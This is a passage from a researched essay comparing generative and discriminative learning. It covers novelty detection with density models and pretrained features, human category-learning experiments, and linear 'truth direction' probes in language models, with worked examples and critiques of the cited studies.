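Another account uses the typical set, the region where nearly all the samples fall. In the bell-curve example, the density is highest at the point where all 3,072 values are zero. But almost every sample lies about 55 from that point, give or take 0.7, while the squeezed inputs lie at about 28. A test that flags unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones would easily catch the squeezed inputs, but it would miss any unfamiliar input with an ordinary density.

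According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some researchers reject this account and blame estimation error instead. If no house number could ever occur in CIFAR-10, its true density there is zero, and any model that gives it a high density is wrong. This argument depends on the two distributions not overlapping. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that we can assume this, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images gives every possible image a nonzero density.

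### The same pipes in three units

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument doesn't depend on which side of that dispute is right. A density is probability per unit of volume, and changing how that volume is measured can change which inputs look unusual.

Suppose a factory makes pipes with radii r between 0 and 1 cm, and the density of radii is exactly 2r. We could also describe each pipe by its cross-section, which is proportional to r², or by how much water flows through it at a given pressure, which for smooth flow is proportional to r⁴. Each measurement determines the other two, so no information is lost. To convert a density to new units, you divide it by the rate at which the new measurement changes with the old one:

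p(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

For r² that rate is 2r, and for r⁴ it is 4r³. With cross-section and flow expressed as fractions of the widest pipe's, the densities are:

| Measurement | Density of a pipe with r = 0.1 | Density of a pipe with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Cross-section | 1 | 1 |
| Flow | 50 | 0.62 |

Even when the densities are exactly right, which pipe a low-density alarm flags depends on what we measure. It flags the narrow pipe if we measure radius and the wide pipe if we measure flow. If we measure cross-section, every pipe has the same density, so the alarm can't distinguish between them.

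Le Lan and Dinh prove that in more than one dimension, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution as it was. The typical-set test depends on the same densities, so a change of coordinates can alter its results too.

The units we use to measure inputs don't affect a perfect generative learner's labels, because a change of units divides p(x|y) by the same factor for every category, and the factor cancels in Bayes' rule. But the units do affect which inputs the learner flags as unfamiliar. This is a serious problem for the idea that a full description of a category automatically provides a novelty detector.

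Li and colleagues make a related point with bell curves. Suppose familiar inputs are centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The usual measure of an alarm is AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A low-density alarm based on the correct model of the familiar inputs has an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model, centred far to the left of all the data, raises it to 0.92, the best possible here, because it assigns lower density to inputs further right, where the unfamiliar inputs happen to be. The best alarm score therefore depends on both the density of familiar inputs, p(x), and where the unfamiliar inputs come from, which we can't learn from the training data.

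### Does knowing the category help?

All of this concerns p(x). A generative classifier also models p(x|y), and one might hope that it would give an image halfway between a cat and a truck a low probability under both categories.

To test this, Fetaya and colleagues gradually blended one image into another from a different category and checked whether the detector accepted the blends as real. With handwritten digits, it accepted every blend for only 0.5% of pairs. With CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend for every pair, even though its threshold was strict enough to reject about a fifth of the real test photographs.

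To find out why the two datasets differ, they pasted the digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. Their model still classified 98% of these images correctly, but blends now had high densities, as they did with CIFAR-10. A full description has to cover the extra detail, which seems to outweigh the part that concerns the category. For the same reason, pairing a photograph with the wrong label barely lowered its density. A log-density gap of about 12 is enough for a classifier to give a label 99.999% probability, and log densities vary by far more than that between images.

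They also proved that a nearly perfect model can be confidently wrong where it assigns high density. The proof relies on how fast volume grows with radius in many dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1.1 has about 10⁴¹ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Suppose one category has a millionth of its members in the inner ball and the rest in the thin shell around it. A model that spreads this category evenly over the larger ball is almost exactly right overall, but it puts almost none of the category in the inner ball. If another category has even a trillionth of its members there, the model assigns the inner ball to that category with near certainty. Moving an ordinary member of the first category inwards from the shell by 0.1 can then change the model's label while raising its density, so a check for low density would miss the error. Real photographs may not be arranged like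 this, but the example rules out any general guarantee based on the model's accuracy.

### Better alarm scores

A likelihood ratio divides an input's density by its density under a background model, which might be trained on noisy copies of the same data. A change of units affects both densities equally, so it cancels. The 2019 paper on likelihood ratios reported large improvements on images and on bacterial gene sequences, but the method has done poorly in later comparisons. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, list an average AUROC of 0.37 for it, where guessing would give 0.5, and only 0.06 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10. The ratio's accuracy depends on the background model, which amounts to a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like.

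A different approach is to change the coordinates on purpose. Instead of modelling pixels, you run each image through a trained network and model the features that come out. The standard score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the input's features, μ is their average over the familiar data and Σ is their covariance. It measures how far an input is from the centre, in units of how much the data normally vary in that direction. This amounts to describing the whole dataset with one bell curve.

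Barkley and colleagues applied the bell curve to features from DINOv3, the successor to the DINOv2 network in the ImageNet comparison, without retraining the network or using any labels. The AUROC averaged 0.991 over six pairs of datasets. A harder test used photographs from 200 ImageNet categories as the familiar data and two sets of pictures of other things as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 0.865 for one set and 0.908 for the other, but only 0.714 and 0.700 with the smallest DINOv3. They also tried a much more elaborate detector, which did no better than the bell curve with the largest network. Results for text were similar. For detecting requests outside an assistant's known topics, the AUROC was 0.79 with features from BERT and 0.90 with features from Qwen3-4B, a newer language model.

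Diffusion models offer a third kind of score. The obvious one is reconstruction error, which is measured by adding noise to an image, having the model remove it, and comparing the result with the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) prove in *DUO* that this error can be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs are always close to −1 or 1, and an unfamiliar input is at 0. Heavy noise hides which of the two values a familiar input started from, so the model's best estimate is near 0. That estimate is almost exactly right for the unfamiliar input but off by about 1 for every familiar one.

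The model's uncertainty about the original is still informative in this case, because it is greatest midway between the two values. *EigenScore* (2025) uses this uncertainty as its score. DUO instead combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the input. Over 12 pairs of datasets, DUO's average AUROC was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore and 0.584 for the diffusion model's plain likelihood. DUO is also more than 30 times as fast as EigenScore. But when the familiar data were CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and the unfamiliar data were celebrity faces, DUO scored 0.544, barely better than guessing.

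The two 2026 papers share six pairs of datasets, and these are the average AUROCs over those pairs:

| Alarm score | Figures in Barkley and colleagues | Figures in Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.37 | – |
| Plain likelihood, diffusion model | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Typical-set test | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Reconstruction error, diffusion model | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| EigenScore | – | 0.89 |
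| DUO | – | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis distance, largest DINOv3 | 0.99 | – |

The columns differ widely where they overlap. For reconstruction error with CIFAR-10 against house numbers, one paper gives 0.39 and the other 0.94. Implementation details evidently matter a great deal, so small differences between methods from different papers don't mean much.

The comparison at the bottom of the table is also uneven. DUO's diffusion model is trained only on the familiar dataset, while DINOv3 had already been trained on an enormous collection of other images, which probably included many faces and house numbers. Even so, one crude bell curve does strikingly well. The features a description uses seem to matter more than how detailed it is.

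Features from a narrow classifier are much less useful. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the task had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. This is good evidence in favor of fuller descriptions, since a learner that keeps only what separates its categories may discard what it needs to recognize an input outside them. Larger networks trained on more varied data keep more of this information, but the features of familiar and unfamiliar images still overlap somewhat. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, a detector trained on examples of both had an AUROC below 0.95 on a difficult test.

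### What an alarm can guarantee

You can guarantee an alarm's rate of false alarms even if the density model behind it is poor. If you set the threshold so that 5% of a large held-out sample of familiar inputs trigger the alarm, then about 5% of future familiar inputs will too, as long as they come from the same distribution.

The guarantee about familiar inputs, however, holds for any score, even a random number. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, you can flag everything below −1.96 or above 1.96, or you can flag only values between −0.063 and 0.063. Both rules flag 5% of familiar inputs. Preferring the first rule requires an assumption about where unfamiliar inputs fall. So there is no matching guarantee about how many unfamiliar inputs an alarm will catch. A high AUROC on house numbers is evidence about other unfamiliar inputs only to the extent that they resemble house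 numbers.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar inputs is hard to use when such inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags are unfamiliar.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect mistakes. Every tissue slide from the new hospital in the Camelyon test comes from a new distribution, so a perfect detector would flag all of them, though the generative classifier labelled about 91% correctly. Training a classifier to be unsure about outliers can make this worse. Li and colleagues found that such training cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. The detector would also miss mistakes on familiar inputs. CelebA's training set includes blond men,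 so the detector would not flag them, but a classifier that relies on the person's sex will mislabel many of them.

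## Do people generalize better when they learn what a category is like than when they learn to tell categories apart?

People may miss a lot if they learn only to tell categories apart, like the network that could tell cats from airplanes and trucks but barely recognized dogs as unfamiliar. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied this, typically by showing two groups the same items from made-up categories and changing only the question each group answers during training. People who learn what the members are like often do better when the question later changes, but the advantage is usually modest, and in some experiments it disappears.

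### Guessing the category and guessing a feature

In classification learning, a person sees an item, guesses its category and then learns the right answer. For example, they might see a drawing of a bug with red markings, a round head and long legs, and guess whether it is an A or a B. In inference learning, the person sees the bug with a feature missing, is told that it is an A, and guesses the missing feature, such as the length of its legs. After feedback, both learners have seen the same complete bug with the same label.

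To classify the bugs, you only need the features that differ between A and B, which psychologists call diagnostic features. To fill in a missing feature, you need to know which features a category's members usually have and how those features go together. Six legs, for example, are typical of both ants and beetles, so they don't help you tell the two apart. Yamauchi and Markman (1998) and Chin-Parker and Ross (2004) found that people learn roughly what each task requires. Classification learners pick up diagnostic features, while inference learners also pick up what is typical.

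Hsu and Griffiths (2010), in *Effects of generative and discriminative learning on use of category variability*, connect this distinction to generative and discriminative models in statistics. A discriminative model is enough to classify items, but guessing an item's features from its category requires a generative model. Kurtz, Conaway and colleagues, in *Learning Categories by Generating Examples*, have people create members of a category.

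People who gain this fuller knowledge can be worse at classification. Anderson, Ross and Chin-Parker (2002) trained people in both ways and tested them on classification. Inference learners did better when they saw only one feature, but classification learners did better when they saw the whole item. Similarly, the generative text classifier gained worst-group accuracy on CivilComments but lost ordinary accuracy.

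The two tasks may not require separate learning systems. In *SUSTAIN*, Love, Medin and Gureckis describe a computer model of human learning that starts with a simple grouping of the items and adds a cluster when it receives surprising information, such as that a bat is a mammal and not a bird. The model can account for both kinds of learning because it forms different clusters depending on the task.

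### When the question changes

In *The effect of training methodology on knowledge representation in categorization*, Hélie, Shamloo and Ell (2017) tested whether people can reuse what they have learned. Sixty-one students learned four categories of striped discs that differed in the tilt of the stripes. The average tilt was about 17° for A, 38° for B, 59° for C and 80° for D. One group answered "A or B?" and "C or D?" over 500 training trials. The other group saw the same discs but answered questions like "Is this an A?". Both groups then had to tell B from C for the first time.

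A student who has learned only the boundaries can't tell a B from a C. The trained boundaries lie at about 28° and 70°. A disc tilted at 38° is steeper than 28°, so it is a B rather than an A. It is also shallower than 70°, so it is a C rather than a D. A disc tilted at 59° also lies between the boundaries, so it gets the same two answers. A student who knows the typical tilt of a B and of a C can tell which category each disc belongs to.

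The groups reached around 77% accuracy by the end of training. The small change in wording had a large effect on the new comparison, where the "A or B?" group scored 56.3%, close to guessing, and the "Is this an A?" group scored 70.9%.

Hélie and colleagues also fitted two models to each student's answers, one with a bell curve for each category and one with only the two trained boundaries. The bell curves fitted better for 21 of the 31 students in the "Is this an A?" group, but for only 12 of the 30 in the other group. They report that the bell-curve students did well on the final test and the boundary students did badly. This result is close to circular, because they used the final test to decide which model fitted. The boundary model can't predict better than guessing on that test, so almost anyone who did well would count as a bell-curve student. The ten boundary students in the "Is this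 an A?" group were also only 55% accurate at the end of training, so they may not have learned any boundary at all. The gap between 56.3% and 70.9% is better evidence because it doesn't depend on these models.

A second experiment, with 59 students, used categories that depended on a combination of tilt and stripe width that is hard to put into words. The gap between the groups did not reliably reappear. Accuracy on the new comparison averaged 69.2%, and the bell-curve model fitted about three quarters of the students in each group. Evidently, people who train only on telling categories apart can also learn a lot about the members, at least when no simple rule is available.

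Hoffman and Rehder (2010) found a related problem with classification training, in an experiment that Hélie and colleagues describe as similar to theirs. Classification learners came to ignore features that didn't help with the current distinction, which put them at a disadvantage when a later distinction depended on one of those features. In Hélie's first experiment, tilt stayed relevant throughout, so the students didn't ignore it, but they learned about it only where the training questions required it.

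Learning how categories differ can also help people generalize. Hélie and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that red fruits taste better than green ones. That person can choose between a new red fruit and a new green one, but can't tell whether either is worth eating. Someone who knows only that red and green fruits are both good has no basis for choosing between them. Hélie and colleagues suggest that knowledge of differences may carry over better to new items under a familiar rule, while knowledge of a category's members carries over better to new questions about familiar items. If so, these experiments favour full descriptions partly because they ask new questions about familiar items.

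### Transfer that mostly failed

Switching from classification to inference is harder than switching from one classification to another. Ell and colleagues found in 2017 that people who classified items by a simple rule on one feature couldn't then fill in missing features correctly. Only people who trained on inference learned how the features went together.

Ell, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and generalization of within-category representations in a rule-based category structure*, tried again with a rule that used two features. Each item was a circle with a line attached. Items in category A had either a large circle and a steep line or a small circle and a shallow line, and items in B had the other two combinations. Within each combination, the larger circles had steeper lines in A and shallower lines in B. After training on either classification or inference, everyone had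 to draw the missing circle or line.

The researchers scored the drawings by the correlation between the part students were shown and the part they drew. The true correlation within a cluster was about 0.94, based on the numbers used to generate the items. Across 110 students, those who trained on inference averaged 0.32 and those who trained on classification averaged 0.19. Both groups had learned something about the internal structure, but neither came close to describing it accurately.

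The inference group had also spent its training practising what it was tested on. In another experiment, with 70 students, Ell and colleagues replaced drawing with a choice between two answers during training. The inference group's advantage disappeared, with an average of 0.10 against 0.13 for the classification group. The earlier advantage may therefore have come from practice. But the new training task was also easier to do without a full description of the category, because the wrong answer always came from the other category and a student could reject it using the same rule that the classification group was learning.

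In the remaining experiment, 72 students saw clusters rotated so that the pattern within each cluster no longer matched the pattern across the whole category. Neither group learned the pattern within clusters, and the inference group didn't even improve during training, so asking people for a fuller description of a category doesn't help if they can't learn that description.

### Studying labelled examples

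People can also learn a category by studying items that already have labels. *Observation versus classification in supervised category learning* (Levering and Kurtz, 2015) compared this with classification, in which people guess the labels, and found that observers learned more about the categories' internal structure.

Other comparisons of the two methods have had mixed results. In *Classification Versus Observation through Within- and Between-Category Comparison*, Perri, Kalish and Corral list nine studies in which classification worked better, two in which observation worked better (including Levering and Kurtz) and two that found no clear difference. The studies vary so much in their materials and tests that it is hard to say why their results differ.

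Perri and colleagues ran their own comparison with photographs of rocks, which they renamed "Froshers" and "Zindles". At regular points during training, they showed students a rock with a label and asked whether the label was right. Among 234 students, observers scored 86.1% on these checks and classifiers 83.1%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the two groups did equally well on a final test. The researchers suspected that the students had practiced too much for a difference to show, so they gave 196 new students less training. This time, observers scored 85.8% on the checks and classifiers 80.6%. Studying the members gave a real but small advantage in how well people learned the categories, which is not a measure of how they handled anything unfamiliar.

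### A narrow category next to a wide one

A learner that models the members of each category also learns how much they vary. The psychologist Lance Rips gave an example of why this matters. A particular kind of coin always has the same diameter, while pizzas come in many sizes. A disc of some in-between size is therefore better classified as a pizza, even if it is closer in size to the coin.

The same thing happens with two bell curves. Let the narrow category have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the wide one have mean 10 and variance 9, so its standard deviation is 3. The categories are equally common. The density of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s is proportional to

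(1/s) exp(−(x − m)² / 2s²)

At x = 4, this is e⁻⁸, or 0.00034, for the narrow category and e⁻²/3, or 0.045, for the wide one. The wide category's value is about 134 times as large, although its mean is 6 away and the narrow category's is only 4 away, because x = 4 is two standard deviations from the wide mean and four from the narrow one.

At x = −10, the wide category is again favored, by about 390 billion to 1, because the point is 10 standard deviations from the narrow mean and only 6.7 from the wide one. The calculation is correct but counterintuitive, since the point is on the far side of the narrow category, 10 away from its mean and 20 away from the wide category's mean. The same reasoning would classify a disc much smaller than the coin as a pizza. The narrow category is favored only between about −5.3 and 2.8, and the wide category is favored everywhere else on the line, in both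 directions.

A logistic regression on x would place a single boundary between the two means and classify −10 as a member of the narrow category with near certainty. This answer has no better basis, though it may look more sensible. The reasonable answer is "neither", as it was at x = 10 in the first number-line example.

### Can a cover story change how people learn?

Hsu and Griffiths used this difference to find out which kind of learning people were doing. They showed students vertical lines from two categories, one 110 to 150 pixels long and the other 300 to 600, and presented them as signs made by two alien tribes. In the generative version, students saw an alien from one of the tribes and, half a second later, the sign it had made. In the discriminative version, they saw the sign first, and an alien translator then reported which tribe it belonged to. Both versions used the same lines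 and labels, and each had 12 students.

The students then sorted eight new lines with lengths between the two sets. Those who had seen the tribes produce their signs put more of these lines in the wide category, as a generative learner should. The difference was clearest for lines of 216 and 233 pixels.

These students switched to the wide category at longer lengths than the model did, though. If you fit a bell curve to each set of lines, the odds are about 6 to 1 that a 183-pixel line belongs to the wide category, even though it is only 53 pixels from the narrow category's average and 267 from the wide one's. Hsu and Griffiths suggest that people may perceive long lines as less varied than they are, that people may not assume bell curves, or that some students in the generative version were still learning discriminatively. They tested new lines only between the two categories, so we don't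 know whether anyone would have accepted the tiny-pizza conclusion on the far side.

Twenty-four students is a small sample, and at least one replication has failed. Jellinek (2020), in *Interaction Between Supervised and Unsupervised Information in Human Category Learning*, reports following the design carefully and not finding the effect in either the original form or modified ones. Jellinek also points out that the two versions differed in the order of alien and sign as well as in the story.

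### Why more examples can shrink a category

Suppose someone draws four numbers at random from a secret set of numbers between 1 and 100, and gets 3, 5, 13 and 19. The set could be all 50 odd numbers, or just the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19. Both fit, but if the set were all the odd numbers, four random draws would be very unlikely to all fall below 20.

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) turned this intuition into the size principle. If each example is a random draw from the concept, a concept with |h| members produces any particular member with probability 1/|h|, and n independent examples with probability 1/|h|ⁿ. The smaller concept, with 9 members, is therefore (50/9)ⁿ times as likely to produce the examples as the larger one, with 50. That ratio is about 5.6 for one example and 950 for four.

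The principle doesn't stop at sensible concepts:

| Possible concept | Members | Support from the four examples, relative to "odd numbers" |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers from 1 to 100 | 100 | 0.06 |
| Odd numbers | 50 | 1 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 953 |
| Odd primes up to 19 | 7 | 2,603 |
| Just 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 24,414 |

By itself, the size principle gives the most support to the list of examples itself, which is useless for generalizing. Bayes' rule multiplies that support by how plausible each concept was beforehand, which is very low for an arbitrary list of four numbers. So the size principle only works together with a preference for simple or natural concepts. Together they give the learner a reason to choose what safety researchers call a conservative concept, a simple one that covers the positive examples and little else.

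It also depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone instead picks numbers at random from 1 to 100 and tells you whether each one is in the set. If the first four are 3, 5, 13 and 19, and the answer is "yes" each time, the odds between "odd numbers" and "odd numbers from 3 to 19" don't change, because either set would make all four answers certain. Researchers call this weak sampling, and they call drawing examples from the concept strong sampling. Hsu and Griffiths make the same distinction between their two kinds of learner. A generative learner assumes that the examples reflect what members of the category are like, while a discriminative learner assumes nothing about how the examples were chosen.

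Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied the size principle to word learning. If you hear a new word applied to three Dalmatians, you have better reason to think it means "Dalmatian" than if you hear it applied to one. If the word meant "dog", you would expect at least one of the three to be another breed.

### When people don't follow the size principle

In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) tested whether extra examples make people more cautious. Their items were rectangles containing a black line, and the category depended on the line's position or height. People saw either four or twelve examples that covered the same range, then judged items outside that range.

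The 300 participants who saw only one category behaved as the size principle predicts. Those who saw twelve examples were about 13 percentage points less likely to accept the outside items than those who saw four. Among the 382 participants who also saw four examples of a second category, the effect reversed for those who chose between the two labels. They were about 7 points more likely to put an in-between item in the first category after seeing twelve examples of it. Those who rated probabilities showed no reliable change.

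The way participants were excluded may have biased the results. The researchers removed people who too often rejected items within the range of the examples, assuming they weren't paying attention. In the one-category experiment, this left 125 people with four examples and 175 with twelve. If the groups started out about equal, the rule removed roughly 80 people from the four-example group and only 30 from the other. Some of the 80 may have been paying attention but generalizing very narrowly. Removing them would make the four-example group appear to generalize more broadly than it did, which would exaggerate the tightening. In the two-category experiment, more people remained in the four-example group (209) than in the twelve-example group (173), which could exaggerate the expansion. Many other studies have found tightening with single categories, so the effect is probably real, but its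 size here is less certain.

A third experiment, with 298 people and two categories, varied what people were told about where the examples came from. When the researchers described all the examples as randomly selected objects, people who saw twelve examples of a category expanded it. When they said that a helpful teacher had chosen the eight extra examples from the category, the extra examples had no effect. The size principle predicts that people will tighten the category in the second case, so they didn't follow it even when they had reason to. But they did stop treating the extra examples as a sign that the category was common.

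This complicates the idea that describing a category makes a learner cautious. People became more cautious as they saw more examples when they had only one category to think about, but adding a contrasting category removed the effect. Classifiers normally learn with contrasting categories.

### Do people build a full description anyway?

Jellinek argues that people build generative models automatically, even when a task doesn't require them. Across three experiments, 207 participants saw groups of circles and estimated either the circles' average size or how much their sizes varied. In one version of the task, groups with a larger average size also had more variation. Participants didn't need this pattern to make their estimates, and none reported noticing it.

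A learner that models everything it sees should notice that groups of circles with more varied sizes tend to have a larger average size, and use this pattern when the picture is unclear. If a group flashes by too quickly to judge its average size, but its sizes obviously vary a lot, the learner should shift its estimate upwards. Jellinek's participants did shift their estimates this way compared with people who saw no such pattern, but only in the second half of the experiment.

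In a further experiment, people first did a very easy sorting task that used only one of the two properties, and got about 90% of the answers right. They then estimated the other property. This time the shift was there from the start, which suggests that they had been learning about the second property during the sorting task, even though the task didn't require it.

This is good evidence that people learn more than they need. But the hidden groups had no labels, so it better supports the claim that people learn p(x) than that they learn p(x|y). The CivilComments experiment suggests that learning p(x) may not be enough to keep people from relying on a shortcut when they choose a label.

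Jellinek also argues that a person with a full description of a category can always use it to draw a boundary. Students who gave different answers in the alien experiment may therefore have learned the same thing and used it differently. Conaway and Kurtz's experiment in *Now you know it, now you don't* supports this. They taught students two categories of house-like drawings that differed in both the roof and the position of the door, so either feature was enough to classify them. When later drawings combined the features in new ways, 58 of 69 students relied on only one. But these students still classified better than chance when shown only the other feature, and some knew it well. Qiu and colleagues found much the same in neural networks, which can learn a core feature and still give it too little weight.

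So a person who generalizes badly may still know enough to do better. This also makes it hard to infer what people have learned from how they classify, as most of these experiments try to do.

### Remembering caricatures

Other evidence suggests that contrast distorts how people picture a category. Goldstone (1996) found that people who learn categories in relation to each other can find caricatures, which exaggerate whatever sets a category apart, easier to classify than average members. Davis and Love (2010) found that people remembered a category's average as shifted away from the category they had contrasted it with. Someone who learned the long alien lines by comparing them with the short ones might remember a typical long line as longer than it was.

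This does little harm to classification. In the number-line example with centres at −1 and 1, suppose a learner remembers them as −1.5 and 1.5. The boundary stays at 0, so every label stays the same. But the odds at x = 1 rise from about 7:1 to about 20:1, which makes the learner overconfident. The learner also thinks the most typical member is 1.5 rather than 1. A learner who uses this description to produce an example of the category, or to judge which of two members is more typical, will err in a consistent direction.

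Caricatures suggest that people store something about a category's members, but that contrast with other categories distorts it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically learn an accurate generative model. It also doesn't fit a learner that stores only a boundary, because a boundary has no average to distort.

### From lines and circles to neural networks

Most of the categories in these experiments vary in one or two ways, and students learned them in an hour or less. Such a category is easy to describe, since a mean and a spread for each feature cover most of it. Photographs are much harder to describe. People learned an extra property of some circles without being asked, but that is weak evidence about whether a network can describe cats well enough for the description to be useful.

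People also start these studies already able to recognize a bug's legs or notice the tilt of a stripe. A network has to learn its features first, so a simple classifier trained on the features of a large pretrained network would be a closer machine counterpart to the people in these studies.

The human experiments also rarely test the kind of failure people worry about in machines. None of the transfer experiments described here trained people on a shortcut and then reversed it. The new comparison between B and C used familiar discs, and the missing-feature tests used familiar kinds of circles and lines.

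Hélie's result applies to machines in one respect. If one classifier learns to separate A from B and another learns to separate C from D, neither provides a boundary between B and C, however well they were trained. Fitting a bell curve to each of the four categories does provide one, because the curves for B and C can be compared. An ordinary image classifier avoids the problem by training on all its categories at once, so it learns to compare every pair. The problem returns when someone adds a new category. A generative learner can fit a density to the new examples without changing the old densities, but a discriminative learner has to learn the boundary between the new category and each old one.

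## Do concept directions inside language models transfer better when built from class averages?

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal features of a large network, so like the people in those experiments, it starts with features that already exist. When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

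Researchers have looked for a "truth direction" by training probes on statements labelled true or false. Such a probe might detect when a model produces statements it internally represents as false, but only if the probe still works on topics and situations missing from its training data.

### Two ways to choose a direction

Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate the labelled examples. The difference of means needs no search. It subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other:

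w = μ₊ − μ₋

LDA fits a bell curve to each class, with the same spread for both, and multiplies the difference of means by Σ⁻¹ to account for how the activations vary within each class. If they vary equally in every direction, LDA gives the difference of means itself. As in Efron's comparison, logistic regression also finds the LDA direction if it has unlimited data from such bell curves. When the classes are equally common, increasing the penalty on large weights moves logistic regression towards the difference of means, so the two methods can give similar directions.

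A difference of means only partly describes a category. Each average describes typical members, but the subtraction removes everything the two classes share, such as the six legs of ants and beetles. The direction also contains no information about how much members vary, so an activation far from all the training data can get a very high score, as x = 10 did on the number line.

### Filters and patterns

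*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses recordings of brain activity to explain what the two kinds of weights mean. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the same interference. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1, even though the second sensor picks up none of that signal.

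A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor, here 1 and 0. A surgeon who mistook the filter for the pattern might cut in the wrong place. With two classes, the difference between the class means is the pattern.

In another of their examples, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. LDA gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, although its average is the same in both classes. This pays off because the noise in the two channels partly cancels. The variance of the weighted sum is

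1.02 + 4(0.15) + 4(−0.30) = 0.42

which is well below the 1.02 in the first channel alone. We can calculate what happens if the noise correlation changes after training and nothing else does:

| Noise covariance in use | Error rate, filter (1, 2) | Error rate, pattern (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30, as in training | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 0 | 11.9% | 6.9% |
| +0.30 | 18.6% | 6.9% |

The filter is much better until the correlation disappears. After that, the second channel adds noise instead of cancelling it. The pattern doesn't use that channel, so its error rate never changes.

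We can also use the pattern to repair the filter. Unlabelled data from the new setting are enough to estimate the new covariance, and multiplying the old pattern by the inverse of that covariance gives weights in the ratio 1 to −2. These weights bring the error back down to 1.0% (bottom row). Haufe and colleagues suggest reusing a pattern this way when two datasets share a signal but contain different noise.

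You can also get a pattern without a generative learner, by multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data. In simulations with 64 channels, patterns recovered this way from logistic regression had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the true pattern, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the filters themselves.

The difference of means has its own serious weakness, because a shortcut shifts the class averages too. In the earlier artificial data with the less noisy core feature, it gives 80% as much weight to a shortcut of size 1 as to the core feature. When the shortcut points the wrong way, the difference of means is wrong about 9% of the time, whereas LDA almost never is. If the shortcut is ten times as large, the difference of means is wrong every time. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a related problem in image networks, where concepts that occur together in the training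 data end up with similar directions.

So class averages should help when the noise changes and hurt when a large shortcut stops working. We need experiments to find out which effect matters more inside a language model.

### Detecting a concept in new data

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on simple statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and tested them on other topics and sentence forms. They used three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of language models. The difference of means transferred worse than logistic regression in the smallest model and about equally well in the two larger ones. In those two, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, regardless of method.

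The choice of training statements mattered more than the choice of method. Adding negated statements about cities improved transfer, mainly to other negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some directions track whether two things are closely associated, as Paris and France are. That association is present both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. If every training statement is affirmative, neither method can separate association from truth.

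*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme transfer failure. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The probes transferred well in the middle layers. Someone testing only on affirmative statements would have seen nearly perfect results from layer 4 onwards.

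The clearest evidence that directions built from class averages transfer better comes from medicine. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) used a language model to rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook style and tested them on held-out questions in the other three. Averaged over four small language models, AUROC fell by 0.095 for logistic regression and by 0.075 for the difference of means, which is built from class averages.

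That is a small advantage, and in two of the four models it was 0.006 or less. It was largest on abbreviated clinical notes, where the difference of means scored 0.070 higher on average. Mishra and colleagues think logistic regression did worse because its penalty on large weights made it fit textbook prose too closely. This seems unlikely, since a stronger penalty would have brought logistic regression closer to the difference of means. A better explanation would be that logistic regression learned to filter out the noise in textbook prose specifically, though they didn't test that.

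More varied training data helped about three times as much as the change of method. Logistic regression trained on a mix of all four styles gained 0.061 on the three harder styles. The logistic probe also lost 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions, and we can't tell from the comparison of styles whether class averages would have lost less.

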